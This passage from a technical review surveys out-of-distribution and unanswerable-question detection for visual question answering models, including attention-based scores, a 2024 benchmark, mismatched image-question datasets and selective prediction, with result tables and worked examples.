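The four models do not show that more detailed cross-modal attention improves detection. BAN was the best on abnormal images and MCAN the worst, although both relate words to image regions. On mismatched pairs, both did worse than the two models with simpler attention. The models also differ in their fusion steps, sizes and numbers of heads, so none of the differences in their results can be attributed to attention alone.

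Regularised MAP gives the strongest results, but it also has the advantage of being trained on anomalies. Lee and colleagues kept the training and test examples separate, though they drew both from TinyImageNet, VNQ and QRPE. The other abnormal images are small and low-resolution, like the TinyImageNet training images. Comparing regularised MAP with ordinary MSP therefore changes both the score and the training.

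A fairer comparison would test both scores on models trained with the same anomalies. Lee and colleagues say that MSP did worse than MAP after attention regularisation, and that MAP became worse after outlier exposure, but they don't give the numbers. In the nearest published comparison on mismatched pairs, which used the modified BUTD on QRPE, MAP reached 89.1 after regularisation and MSP reached 79.8 after outlier exposure. That difference of about nine points is evidence that training attention weights is a useful way to detect anomalies, but it is much smaller than the nearly 44 points by which regularisation improved the modified BUTD's MAP result.

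## The 2024 benchmark with more realistic shifts

VQA users rarely send handwritten digits or film reviews, so Shi and Lee doubted that tests with such inputs showed how a detector would perform in practice. In a paper for WACV 2024, a computer vision conference, they built a benchmark from other VQA datasets, most of which pair each picture with a sensible question about it. They also ruled out outlier exposure, so no detector could learn from examples of the anomalies.

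### The normal and shifted data

The normal inputs come from VQA v2. Its photographs are mostly sharp and well framed, and each shows at least one of 80 common kinds of object. The shifted inputs come from seven test sets:

| Test set | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | phone photographs by blind users, often blurred or badly framed | mostly about what an object is or what is written on it |
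| GQA | photographs that also belong to VQA v2 | generated from a grammar, with many relations such as "to the left of" |
| CLEVR | computer-rendered shapes on a grey background | generated from a grammar, often long |
| Abstract Scenes | cartoons assembled from clip art | written by people under instructions similar to VQA v2's |
| Swapped question | VQA v2 | random questions from the shifted datasets |
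| Swapped image | random images from the shifted datasets | VQA v2 |
| QRPE | VQA v2 | VQA v2, but about something the image does not show |

Swapping introduces unfamiliar content and also mismatches the question and image. For example, a model trained on VQA v2 might receive a CLEVR question about a metal cube with a photograph of a street. For each test set, Shi and Lee sampled 50,000 normal and 50,000 shifted inputs and computed the AUROC of every score.

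### How the scores work

Shi and Lee tested 28 combinations of model and score, all of which appear in *Supplementary for Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* (2024). The most successful on average was I2Q, a model that learns to produce questions from images. Its score is the typical probability it gives to each word of the question $q$, given the image $i$:

$$f_{\text{I2Q}}(q, i) = p(q \mid i)^{1/|q|}$$

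where $|q|$ is the number of words. Suppose the five words of "What color is the bus?" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for a picture of a bus. Their product is 0.032, and its fifth root is 0.50. If the picture shows no bus and the last probability falls to 0.001, the score falls to 0.17. Taking the root keeps long questions from scoring low merely because they multiply more probabilities.

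I2Q measures how likely the question is given the image, $p(q \mid i)$. The probability of the whole pair is $p(q, i) = p(i)\,p(q \mid i)$, but Shi and Lee left out $p(i)$, the probability of the image itself, because density models for images are difficult to fit. A strange image therefore lowers the score only if it makes the question less likely. Shi and Lee also trained a language model that computes the same score from the question alone.

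Reconstruction scores were among the weakest. RIAD, the image-filling method described earlier, averaged an AUROC of 0.361, and LangVAE, which measures how well a network can rebuild a question, averaged 0.586.

Shi and Lee computed MSP for BUTD, MCAN and X-VLM, which answer 67.0%, 69.4% and 78.1% of VQA v2 questions correctly, respectively. X-VLM's image encoder starts as Swin, a pretrained vision transformer, and its question encoder starts as part of the language model BERT. Six cross-modal layers follow the two encoders.

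The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features $z$ lie from the average of the normal training data, relative to how much those features usually vary. Shi and Lee use its negative, so that normal inputs score higher:

$$f_{\text{Maha}}(z) = -\sqrt{(z - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input at (10, 0) is at distance 1, while an input at (0, 3) is at distance 3, because 3 is an unusual value for the second feature. Shi and Lee measured this distance separately in the image features, the question features and the joint features produced by fusion.

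The remaining scores are versions of MAP, the largest attention weight, averaged over the relevant heads and layers. Shi and Lee computed it from the cross-modal layers, as Lee and colleagues had, and also from the attention among image regions and the attention among question words. Their combined score is the mean of the three, so two thirds of it comes from attention that does not relate the image to the question.

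### Which scores did best

| AUROC | Abstract Scenes | Swapped image | VizWiz | CLEVR | GQA | Swapped question | QRPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.606 | 0.500 | 0.768 | 0.983 | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.439 | 0.725 |
| I2Q | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.729 | 0.983 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.620 | **0.817** |
| BUTD, MSP | 0.608 | 0.529 | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.512 | 0.580 | 0.698 | 0.629 |
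| MCAN, MSP | 0.591 | 0.518 | 0.794 | 0.667 | 0.506 | 0.573 | **0.739** | 0.627 |
| X-VLM, MSP | 0.656 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.670 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| X-VLM, distance in image features | **0.999** | 0.732 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.442 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.746 |
| X-VLM, distance in question features | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.593 | 0.940 | 0.686 | 0.875 | 0.432 | 0.651 |
| X-VLM, distance in joint features | 0.705 | 0.640 | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.534 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.688 |
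| X-VLM, image attention | 0.495 | 0.671 | 0.849 | 0.985 | 0.332 | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.625 |
| X-VLM, question attention | 0.570 | 0.500 | 0.960 | 0.999 | **0.916** | **0.999** | 0.605 | 0.793 |
| X-VLM, cross-modal attention | 0.528 | **0.816** | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.578 | 0.922 | 0.680 | 0.759 |
| X-VLM, combined attention | 0.562 | 0.630 | 0.953 | **1.000** | 0.880 | 0.998 | 0.652 | 0.811 |

In X-VLM, cross-modal attention was a better score than MSP on average (0.759 against 0.644). It was slightly better in MCAN (0.666 against 0.627) and worse in BUTD (0.559 against 0.629).

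In the 2021 study, MAP detected abnormal images with AUROCs of about 0.9, but with BUTD on Shi and Lee's swapped images it reached only 0.583. The very small images in the earlier study may have been easy to detect, which would explain the drop, although Shi and Lee also used a different object detector and no temperature.

I2Q's lead does not show that cross-modal attention is unnecessary. Shi and Lee built I2Q as an encoder–decoder transformer, in which each word normally attends to the encoded image, but its score uses the probability of the question, not the attention weights. Like the 2021 study, the benchmark includes no score that uses both image and question but comes from a model without cross-modal attention.

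### How the average penalises one-modality scores

X-VLM's image features separated cartoons from photographs almost perfectly, at 0.999, while its combined attention reached only 0.562. The image features still have the lower average, because a score that ignores the question has no way to detect a swapped question. It should also stay near 0.5 on GQA and QRPE, whose images come from VQA v2. Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar image would therefore have an average of

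$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.5}{7} \approx 0.79$$

which is below I2Q's 0.817. The same limit applies to a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions, which should stay near 0.5 on cartoons, swapped images and QRPE.

Averaging only over the sets that contain the relevant kind of novelty changes the order:

| Mean AUROC | Four sets with unfamiliar images | Four sets with unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
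| X-VLM, distance in image features | 0.92 | – |
| X-VLM, question attention | – | 0.97 |
| I2Q | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| X-VLM, combined attention | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| X-VLM, cross-modal attention | 0.78 | 0.82 |

VizWiz and CLEVR count in both columns. Detecting unfamiliar images didn't require a VQA model. Swin's features, before any training on questions, reached 0.933 on VizWiz, 0.997 on CLEVR and 0.983 on cartoons.

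The overall average is still a reasonable measure for someone who wants a single score for every kind of anomaly, but that person could also run both an image detector and a question detector. None of the 28 configurations combines X-VLM's image-feature distance with its question attention, but choosing the better of the two on each set would give an average of 0.89. A real combination would do somewhat worse, because nobody would know in advance which to use.

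### Where cross-modal information helps

MSP did best on QRPE, the set on which separate detectors should fail. MCAN's MSP reached 0.739, compared with 0.680 for X-VLM's cross-modal attention and 0.620 for I2Q. This agrees with the 2021 result for the modified BUTD.

Some of MSP's success may come from the questions themselves. X-VLM's question attention reached 0.605 on QRPE without using the image, which suggests that QRPE's questions differ from typical VQA questions. Shi and Lee also noticed that MSP tends to be high when a question has few plausible answers, such as yes or no, and low when it asks for the time or someone's height. If QRPE contains fewer yes/no questions than VQA v2, its MSP would be lower even if the images showed the objects mentioned in the questions. Scoring the same questions with such images would test this.

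Cross-modal attention did best on swapped images, where its AUROC of 0.816 was the highest of all 28 configurations, ahead of I2Q (0.792) and X-VLM's image features (0.732). These images are unfamiliar and also don't match their questions, and cross-modal attention probably reflects the mismatch as well. The mismatch is usually much more obvious than in QRPE, where the questions are generally plausible for the scene. This result is the benchmark's best evidence that cross-modal attention weights contain useful information that single-modality scores lack.

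### Whether fusion dilutes the evidence

On most sets, X-VLM's joint features were worse for detection than its image or question features. Their AUROC was 0.705 on cartoons, against 0.999 for the image features, and 0.685 on swapped questions, against 0.875 for the question features. The joint features beat both only on QRPE. Shi and Lee speculate that fusion dilutes the information from each modality, making an input that is abnormal in just one modality harder to recognise.

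These results use the full features, so they are better evidence for such a loss than the 2021 study's two-dimensional plot. The loss is largest in BUTD. The average of its region features detected CLEVR with an AUROC of 0.996 and cartoons with 0.946, while its fused vector reached only 0.412 and 0.365. Losing information should move an AUROC towards 0.5, not below it, so dilution alone doesn't explain these numbers. BUTD's fused vectors for cartoons were usually closer to the normal average than those for normal photographs.

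The evidence may also survive fusion but have little effect on the distance. Suppose there are $n$ independent, normally distributed features with a variance of 1, and an anomaly shifts one of them by 5. The squared distance averages $n$ for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$, and $n + 25$ for anomalies. With 10 features, the extra 25 is large compared with the standard deviation of 4.5, and the AUROC is about 0.98. With 1,000 features, the standard deviation is 45 and the AUROC is only about 0.65, even though the shift is still 5.

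*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. Keeping only the most relevant directions in the features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the anomalies, and the best directions for one kind of anomaly made other kinds harder to detect.

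The Mahalanobis distance also works best when the normal features form a single Gaussian cloud. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report that feature vectors often vary too much in length for this. Scaling every vector to the same length improved detection in tests of 44 models. Shi and Lee's formula has no such step, and their joint features don't seem to form a single cloud. Among the inputs Shi and Lee show, the ones that X-VLM's joint features ranked as most normal were all yes/no questions. Such questions appeared among the 500 highest-scoring VQA inputs about twice as often as expected by chance. They make up about 38% of VQA, so they may pull the average towards themselves and make other questions look abnormal.

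A simple classifier trained on X-VLM's frozen joint features could test the dilution hypothesis. If the classifier could separate cartoons from photographs, the evidence would still be present after fusion, and the problem would be the distance measure. Shi and Lee did not run this test.

Fusion may also affect the two modalities unequally. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) measured Mahalanobis distances in PaliGemma, a generative model with three billion parameters. Before training on VQA v2, the distance in the joint features correlated about equally with the distances in the image features (0.32) and the question features (0.34). After training, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.48. In the paper's supplement, about 46% of the inputs with unusual joint features had an unusual question with an ordinary image, and only 10% had the reverse. This difference is partly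 because the datasets contain more unusual questions than unusual images.

X-VLM's joint features show the opposite tendency, detecting cartoons with ordinary questions (0.705) better than ordinary photographs with GQA's questions (0.534). If dilution occurs, the model probably determines which modality it affects more.

Using both modalities does not necessarily weaken detection. *'No' Matters* (2025), a study of conversations about images, reports that combining image and dialogue detection worked better on unseen categories than using either alone.

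### What pretraining contributes

Unlike BUTD and MCAN, X-VLM was jointly pretrained on large collections of images and text before its training on VQA v2. To test whether this mattered, Shi and Lee trained a second X-VLM from the same Swin and BERT weights but without the joint pretraining. Its combined attention had an average AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.811 for the original.

Although the averages are similar, with joint pretraining the AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.630 on swapped images and fell from 0.681 to 0.652 on QRPE. Shi and Lee give a single result for each model, so it's unclear how much of these changes would remain if they repeated the training.

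The comparison covers only combined attention, which depends mostly on attention within each modality, so it doesn't show how joint pretraining affects cross-modal attention. Both versions of X-VLM also benefit from what Swin and BERT had already learned. This may explain much of their advantage over MCAN, whose question attention averaged 0.552, compared with 0.793 for X-VLM and 0.661 for BERT before any training on VQA.

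Training on VQA made the attention weights more useful. The average for image attention rose from 0.424 in Swin to 0.625 in X-VLM, while the average for distance in the image features stayed almost the same (0.745 and 0.746). Shi and Lee conclude that multimodal training changes attention dynamics more than the usefulness of the features. They did not train BERT on VQA questions alone, so the improvement in question attention might come simply from learning what VQA questions look like.

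### Recognising a dataset instead of an anomaly

A high AUROC on this benchmark may mean only that a score distinguishes one dataset from another. The language model reached 0.869 on GQA and 0.983 on CLEVR without images. Both datasets use questions generated from a grammar, which are worded differently from questions people write. A user could ask about the same object in either style, and the style alone would be little indication of whether the model could answer.

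Some questions in GQA and VizWiz could easily have appeared in VQA v2, so Shi and Lee checked how well each dataset can be distinguished from VQA v2. They trained versions of X-VLM to do this using labelled examples, and reached AUROCs of 0.936 for GQA and 0.999 for VizWiz. They treat these figures as estimates of the highest achievable AUROC, although a better classifier might exceed them.

On GQA, X-VLM's question attention had already reached 0.916 without using the image or any labelled anomalies. The trained classifier could therefore have identified GQA almost entirely from the wording of the questions.

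BERT's results are even harder to interpret as anomaly detection. Before any training on VQA, its largest attention weights separated VQA v2 from CLEVR with an AUROC of 0.977 and from GQA with 0.782. Neither BERT nor the formula for the score contained any information about what was normal in VQA v2, so the score must have reflected some general property of the text. Length is a likely candidate, as it was for the film reviews in the 2021 study, because CLEVR questions tend to be long. Length doesn't explain everything, since BERT's question attention scored 0.449 on VizWiz while X-VLM's scored 0.960.

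Even when people write the questions, a classifier can often tell which dataset a question came from. In *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2018) trained a small network to tell whether an example came from the original VQA dataset or from Visual7W, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about photographs. The network averaged each question's word vectors, so it had no information about word order. It identified the right dataset 76.3% of the time from the question and 52.3% of the time from the image, where guessing would give 50%. After they removed VQA's yes/no questions, accuracy from the question alone was still 69.7%.

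*Question Generation for Evaluating Cross-Dataset Shifts in Multi-modal Grounding* (2022) gives "Can you please" and "Please tell me" as openings peculiar to VizWiz questions. A polite request about an ordinary photograph could therefore look abnormal because of its first three words. Rewriting VizWiz and GQA questions in the style of VQA v2, while keeping their meaning, would show how much each AUROC depends on such phrases.

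Images can also contain clues to which dataset they came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), neural networks identified which of three large web collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. Ahmed and Courville had already objected to treating other datasets as anomalies for this reason in *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019). When *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) redesigned image benchmarks so that a dog counted as a dog whichever dataset it came from, existing detectors did much worse.

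Which method ranks first also depends on the test sets. I2Q leads combined attention by 0.817 to 0.811, but without the cartoons, combined attention would lead by 0.852 to 0.827. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, found that the choice of anomalies affected results more than the choice of detector, mainly in image classification.

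*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) suggests a likely reason for I2Q's lead. Across 14 pairs of text datasets, scores based on the probability of the text did better than scores based on a classifier's confidence when the background style changed, and worse when the meaning changed. GQA and CLEVR differ strongly from VQA v2 in style, which favours I2Q. QRPE keeps the style of VQA v2, and MSP did better than I2Q on it.

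### Later use of the benchmark's methods

Huang and colleagues cite Shi and Lee for their use of the Mahalanobis distance but apply it to whole datasets. Across ten VQA datasets, PaliGemma trained on VQA v2 tended to be less accurate on those with a larger average distance. The correlation was −0.63 for question features, −0.74 for image features and −0.78 for joint features. Joint features can be useful for comparing datasets even if they are poor at identifying single unexpected inputs, because averaging over thousands of inputs removes much of the noise. With only ten datasets, the differences between these correlations are not strong evidence that one kind of feature is best.

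Huang and colleagues also examined how PaliGemma divides its attention. For inputs close to the training data, question tokens gave 1.90 times as much attention to other question tokens as to the image. For distant inputs the ratio was 1.42, so the image's share rose from roughly 34% to 41%. This shows that unfamiliar inputs do not simply weaken the connection between question and image. The finding doesn't directly contradict MAP, because the total attention on an image can rise while its largest single weight falls.

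Repeating Shi and Lee's benchmark with current generative models, such as GPT-4o and LLaVA, would require a new definition of normal data because these models learn from large multimodal collections. If a model has trained on both VQA v2 and GQA, a score that separates the two datasets does not identify inputs that are unfamiliar to that model. *OODBench* (2026) says that unfamiliar inputs to such models have received little research attention, partly because suitable benchmarks are scarce.

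## Questions that the image cannot answer

A question about an airliner has no right answer if the picture doesn't show one, even when the question and the picture are each ordinary. The 2021 study and the 2024 benchmark both took such mismatched pairs from QRPE, a 2017 dataset for studying whether a question is relevant to an image.

### How researchers built mismatched pairs

Work on this topic began with *Question Relevance in VQA* (Ray, Christie and colleagues, 2016), which introduced two datasets. VNQ, which the 2021 study also used, mixes 121,512 questions from the original VQA dataset with 9,952 questions that need no image, such as "What is the national anthem of Great Britain?". VTFQ pairs VQA questions with random images. Three workers judged whether the question applied to the image in each pair, and the majority said it did not for 79% of the 10,793 pairs.

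VNQ hardly tests the relation between image and question. A small recurrent network that received only the part of speech of each word ("pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, verb" for "What is the man doing?") identified the non-visual questions with 92.3% accuracy, only 1.5 points below BUTD's regularised MAP in the 2021 study. *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering* (2018) reused the non-visual questions and listed their lack of variety as a limitation.

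*The Promise of Premise* (Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced QRPE. A premise is a fact about the image that a question implies. "What brand of racket is the man holding?" implies that there is a man, that there is a racket, and that he is holding it. Mahendru and colleagues extracted premises with a parser, looked for images in which exactly one premise was false, and kept the one that looked most like the question's original image. About 93% of the 53,911 false premises concern a missing object, and the rest concern an incompatible attribute, such as a green object where the question mentions a red one. When they checked 1,000 examples by hand, 97.3% of the premises were indeed false.

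QRPE pairs each question with one image that fits and one that doesn't, so a detector that looks only at the question gets 50%. Shi and Lee's benchmark lacks this safeguard because it compares QRPE's mismatched pairs with ordinary pairs from VQA v2. Mahendru and colleagues left counting questions and questions about whether something exists out of QRPE, since these don't imply the object is there. The benchmark's two groups therefore contain different types of question, which makes it more likely that MSP's lead on QRPE came partly from question type.

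### Comparing the question with a caption

Ray and colleagues' best detectors first turn the image into text. A captioning model describes the image, two recurrent networks convert the caption and the question into vectors, and a small classifier predicts whether the question fits the caption. If the caption describes a cat on a sofa, "What is the girl wearing?" probably doesn't apply. In a variant, the captioning model learns to write questions instead of captions, and the classifier compares the generated question with the user's.

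| Detector | Accuracy on VTFQ (%) |
|---|---|
| Probability of the question under the question-writing model | 57.4 |
| Entropy of the VQA model's answer probabilities | 59.7 |
| Classifier trained on those answer probabilities | 64.2 |
| Question compared with a caption | 74.5 |
| Question compared with a generated question | 74.6 |

Each figure is the average of the accuracy on relevant pairs and the accuracy on irrelevant pairs, so guessing gives 50%. The weakest detector uses the same idea as I2Q, whose lowest AUROC in the 2024 benchmark was also on mismatched pairs. The probability of a question depends on both the image and how common the question's wording is, so a common question can score well even when paired with the wrong image.

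Mahendru and colleagues tested the caption method on QRPE against two VQA models that they retrained to predict relevance:

| Accuracy on QRPE (%) | All | Missing object | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA model without attention | 66.5 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| VQA model with co-attention | 70.7 | 71.4 | 61.5 |
| Question compared with a caption | 74.4 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| Question and premises compared with a caption | 75.3 | 76.7 | 56.0 |

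The co-attention model beat the one without attention by 4.2 points, and by 8.5 on attributes. This favours cross-modal attention, although the two models also encode the question differently. Yet the caption method did better overall, even though its captioning model has no access to the question. As Mahendru and colleagues point out, the caption method benefited from extra training data. That data came from COCO, the photograph collection that also supplied QRPE's images. On attributes, the co-attention model did best, perhaps because a caption can easily mention a bus and omit its colour.

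Lee and colleagues give 76.7% for the earlier detector on QRPE, which is the same as the figure for missing objects. If they tested on all of QRPE, BUTD's 78.0% should be compared with 75.3%.

### Why random pairs are easier

The detectors above learn from labelled pairs. In *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023) avoid the need for labelled data by pairing each training image with a question asked about another image and treating the pair as unanswerable. They inspected 100 such pairs and found that 77 were unanswerable. The other 23 were answerable and therefore mislabelled, as happens with questions like "Is this indoors or outdoors?".

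Random pairing leaves the images and the questions themselves normal, so the model can only succeed by relating one to the other. Given equal numbers of real and random pairs, an ideal classifier would assign a real pair the probability

$$D(v, q) = \frac{p(v, q)}{p(v, q) + p(v)\,p(q)}$$

This depends only on the ratio $p(v,q) / (p(v)\,p(q))$, which equals $p(q \mid v)/p(q)$. The ratio measures how much more often a question accompanies an image than chance would predict. I2Q uses only the numerator, $p(q \mid v)$, so it doesn't correct for how common the question is.

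Suppose questions about forks make up 1 in 1,000 questions overall and 1 in 50 questions about photographs of meals. The ratio of the rate for a type of photograph to the overall rate is then 20 for meals and close to 0 for baseball. A model can tell these two cases apart by recognising a meal, without finding a fork. This shortcut fails if the picture shows a meal with chopsticks instead of a fork.

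Mahendru and colleagues compared two datasets that pair questions with irrelevant images, VTFQ and QRPE. A question about the colour of a fork is paired with a picture of a man playing baseball in VTFQ, and with a picture of a similar meal with chopsticks in QRPE. Measured by an image classifier's features, the irrelevant image was on average nearly twice as far from a relevant one in VTFQ as in QRPE. The caption method still scored about 74% on both, but it had roughly ten times as many training pairs for QRPE.

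### Training and testing on unanswerable questions

Zhang and colleagues use models with sigmoid outputs. For a randomly paired image and question, the training target is zero for every answer. At test time, the model declines to answer if its largest output falls below a threshold. The 2021 study did not include this score. Zhang and colleagues call it MSP when the model has had only ordinary training.

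They also create subtler mismatches by replacing some of an image's regions with regions from another image. If 9 of the 36 original regions remain, the target for the correct answer drops from 1 to 0.25. Their final version multiplies the outputs of two models, one trained with only random pairs and the other with both random pairs and swapped regions. An answer that scores 0.9 from one model and 0.3 from the other gets a final score of 0.27.

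Their test set, RGQA, starts from GQA and contains four kinds of unanswerable question:

| Subset | Source of the question |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Easy | the 50 questions that CLIP rates least similar to the image |
| CLIP-Hard | a sample from the 2,500 that CLIP rates most similar |
| PT-Easy | the original question with its objects replaced at random |
| PT-Hard | the original question with a changed attribute or spatial relation |

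Eight annotators checked the candidates, which left 29,046 unanswerable questions to set against 26,591 answerable ones.

The measure combines detection with accuracy. As the threshold varies, a curve shows the share of answerable questions that the model both accepts and answers correctly, against the share of unanswerable ones it wrongly accepts. A model with 60% accuracy can get an area of at most 60, and it gets 30 if it rejects at random. The table shows the areas for LXMERT, a pretrained dual-stream transformer:

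| Area under the curve | CLIP-Easy | CLIP-Hard | PT-Easy | PT-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns checked against detected objects | 38.4 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| MSP | 42.4 | 42.6 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.7 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 47.8 |
| Question compared with a caption | 60.4 | 41.3 | 53.1 | 33.2 | 47.0 |
| Random pairs, only those CLIP rates similar | 53.6 | 51.4 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 48.7 |
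| Random pairs | 60.5 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| Final version | 61.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

Random pairing accounts for most of the improvement over MSP, and the additions contribute less than a point. It also raised the average for BUTD from 36.5 to 47.0. LXMERT's accuracy on GQA's own test questions changed by at most 1.5 points, so the method avoided the large accuracy losses that outlier exposure caused for BUTD in the 2021 study.

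Training only on the harder random pairs barely helped with hard questions and lowered the CLIP-Easy score by about seven points. The caption method did nearly as well as random pairing on CLIP-Easy but fell far behind on PT-Hard, where the mismatch may be a single word such as "left". People also found the hard subsets more difficult. The final version nearly matched people on the easy subsets but remained well behind them on the hard ones.

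Zhang and colleagues write that scores requiring no further training do not improve on MSP. That is true of BUTD and UNITER, a single-stream transformer, but in their LXMERT results the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP by five points. They also did not test a detector that uses only the question. Replacing an object at random can produce a question that sounds odd even without the image, so such a detector may be able to identify some PT-Easy questions from their wording.

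In their comparison of nine VQA models, dividing the area by a model's accuracy gives an AUROC for separating correctly answered questions from unanswerable ones. With MSP on CLIP-Hard, the AUROC is 0.68 for BUTD, 0.69 for UNITER, 0.70 for LXMERT and 0.72 for VinVL, a larger and more accurate model. Transformers with many attention layers and extensive pretraining were thus hardly better at recognising these mismatches than the much simpler BUTD. Their areas were larger mainly because they answered more questions correctly. If LXMERT's accuracy stayed near 60%, random pairing raised its AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.85 without any change of architecture.

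Zhang and colleagues found the weakness of such transformers surprising because their pretraining usually includes a task in which the model must tell matching image–text pairs from random ones. The weakness may arise because later training on VQA contains only matching pairs, so the model is not trained to reflect a mismatch in its answer scores.

### Declining to answer

Instead of asking whether a question fits the image, a system can estimate whether its answer will be right and decline if the chance is too low. This is selective prediction. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought it to VQA. Let $g(x_i)$ be 1 if the system answers question $i$ and 0 if it declines. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is its average error on those:

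$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i \big(1 - \text{Acc}_i\big)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

$\text{Acc}_i$ lies between 0 and 1, because an answer that only a few of the human annotators gave earns partial credit.

Take five questions on which a model has confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and suppose the answers at 0.80 and 0.30 are wrong:

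| Threshold | Answered | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 40% |

A user who tolerates no errors gets two answers. If a better confidence score lowered the wrong answer's confidence from 0.80 to 0.50, the same user would get three, even though the model's answers had not changed. For a given set of answers, the number this user gets depends only on the order of the confidences.

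Whitehead and colleagues trained a small network, the selector, to predict the accuracy of each answer. Its inputs are the VQA model's internal features for the image, the question and their combination, together with the answer probabilities. They trained it on 86,000 examples that the VQA model had not been trained on.

| Coverage at 1% risk (%) | MSP | Selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
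| Pythia, a version of BUTD | 5.8 | 8.3 | 60.3 |
| ViLBERT, dual-stream | 7.5 | 11.3 | 63.0 |
| VisualBERT, single-stream | 6.9 | 10.7 | 64.0 |
| CLIP-ViL | 6.8 | 15.7 | 65.7 |

The selector more than doubled CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk. At 20% risk it made almost no difference (82.7% against 82.3%), so it is mainly useful for picking out the few answers that are nearly certain to be right. The extra training examples don't explain the gain, because coverage at low risk was worse when Whitehead and colleagues gave them to the VQA model instead and used MSP.

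The selector depended heavily on fused features, which combine the image and the question. Its coverage at 1% risk was 13.3% with fused features alone, 0.02% with question features alone, and zero with image features alone. In the 2024 benchmark, however, fused features were worse than single-modality ones at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar input. The two results are compatible because whether an answer is right depends on both the image and the question, while a cartoon is recognisable from the image alone.

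*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead et al., 2023) mixed VQA v2 with AdVQA, whose questions came from a process designed to make VQA models fail. Even when only 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, a model using MSP could answer fewer than 5% of all questions at 1% risk. A small share of adversarial questions can have this effect because the risk limit allows few errors. A model that answers 300 of 1,000 questions at 1% risk can make at most three errors. If 100 of the 1,000 questions are adversarial, four confident mistakes among them exceed the limit.

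Dancette and colleagues addressed this by changing how the selector gets its training labels. A model answers most of its own training questions correctly, so a selector trained on those answers learns to accept nearly everything. They split the data into parts and, for each part, trained a model on the rest and had it answer the questions it had not seen. The selector was trained on those results, and coverage on the 10% mixture rose to 25.4%.

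On VQA v2 alone, their method reached 32.9%, about double the earlier record of 15.8%, but much of the gain came from using a stronger VQA model, OFA-Large. An ordinary selector already reached 31.5% with OFA-Large, and their method reached 18.4% with CLIP-ViL, the model behind the earlier record.

### Being wrong and being abnormal

An anomaly detector and a selector can correctly give opposite results for the same input. Suppose a model was trained on photographs and reads clocks badly. A clear street photograph with the question "What time does the clock show?" is a normal input, so the detector should accept it, but the selector should reject it because the model's answer will probably be wrong. A cartoon of a girl with a red ball is unlike the training images, so the detector should flag it, but the selector should accept it with the question "What color is the ball?" because the model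 may well answer correctly.

Dancette and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters in practice. Neither using features from OOD detectors nor training on known OOD examples improved on a selector trained only on normal data. However, AdVQA's questions have answers, so these results provide little evidence about mismatched image-question pairs.

Both should decline to answer the question about the missing airliner. But a selector trained only on answerable questions has had no examples like this one. Whitehead and colleagues show one false-premise question that their selector declined to answer and MSP answered. They also report that an earlier selector for text questions failed to generalise to unanswerable questions from the same domain. A selector may therefore need mismatched pairs in its training data, as the detectors did.

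### Unsolvable questions for generative models

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether generative models decline questions that have no right answer. Using MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, they removed the correct option from 820 questions, replaced the options in 919 with those of an unrelated question, and replaced the image in 356 with an unrelated one. They picked the new images at random and checked them by hand, so these pairs resemble VTFQ more than QRPE.

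A model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and also declines the altered one. A model that always declines therefore scores zero. Miyai and colleagues used three prompts. The plain prompt gives no hint that a question might be unsolvable. The option prompt adds a choice stating that the image and question are irrelevant to each other. The instruction prompt tells the model to give that reply if the image doesn't fit. These are the results for unrelated images:

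| Score (%) | Plain | Option | Instruction | Original questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0 | 39.3 | 31.7 | 68.8 |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.0 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 29.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 71.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.4 | 50.6 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
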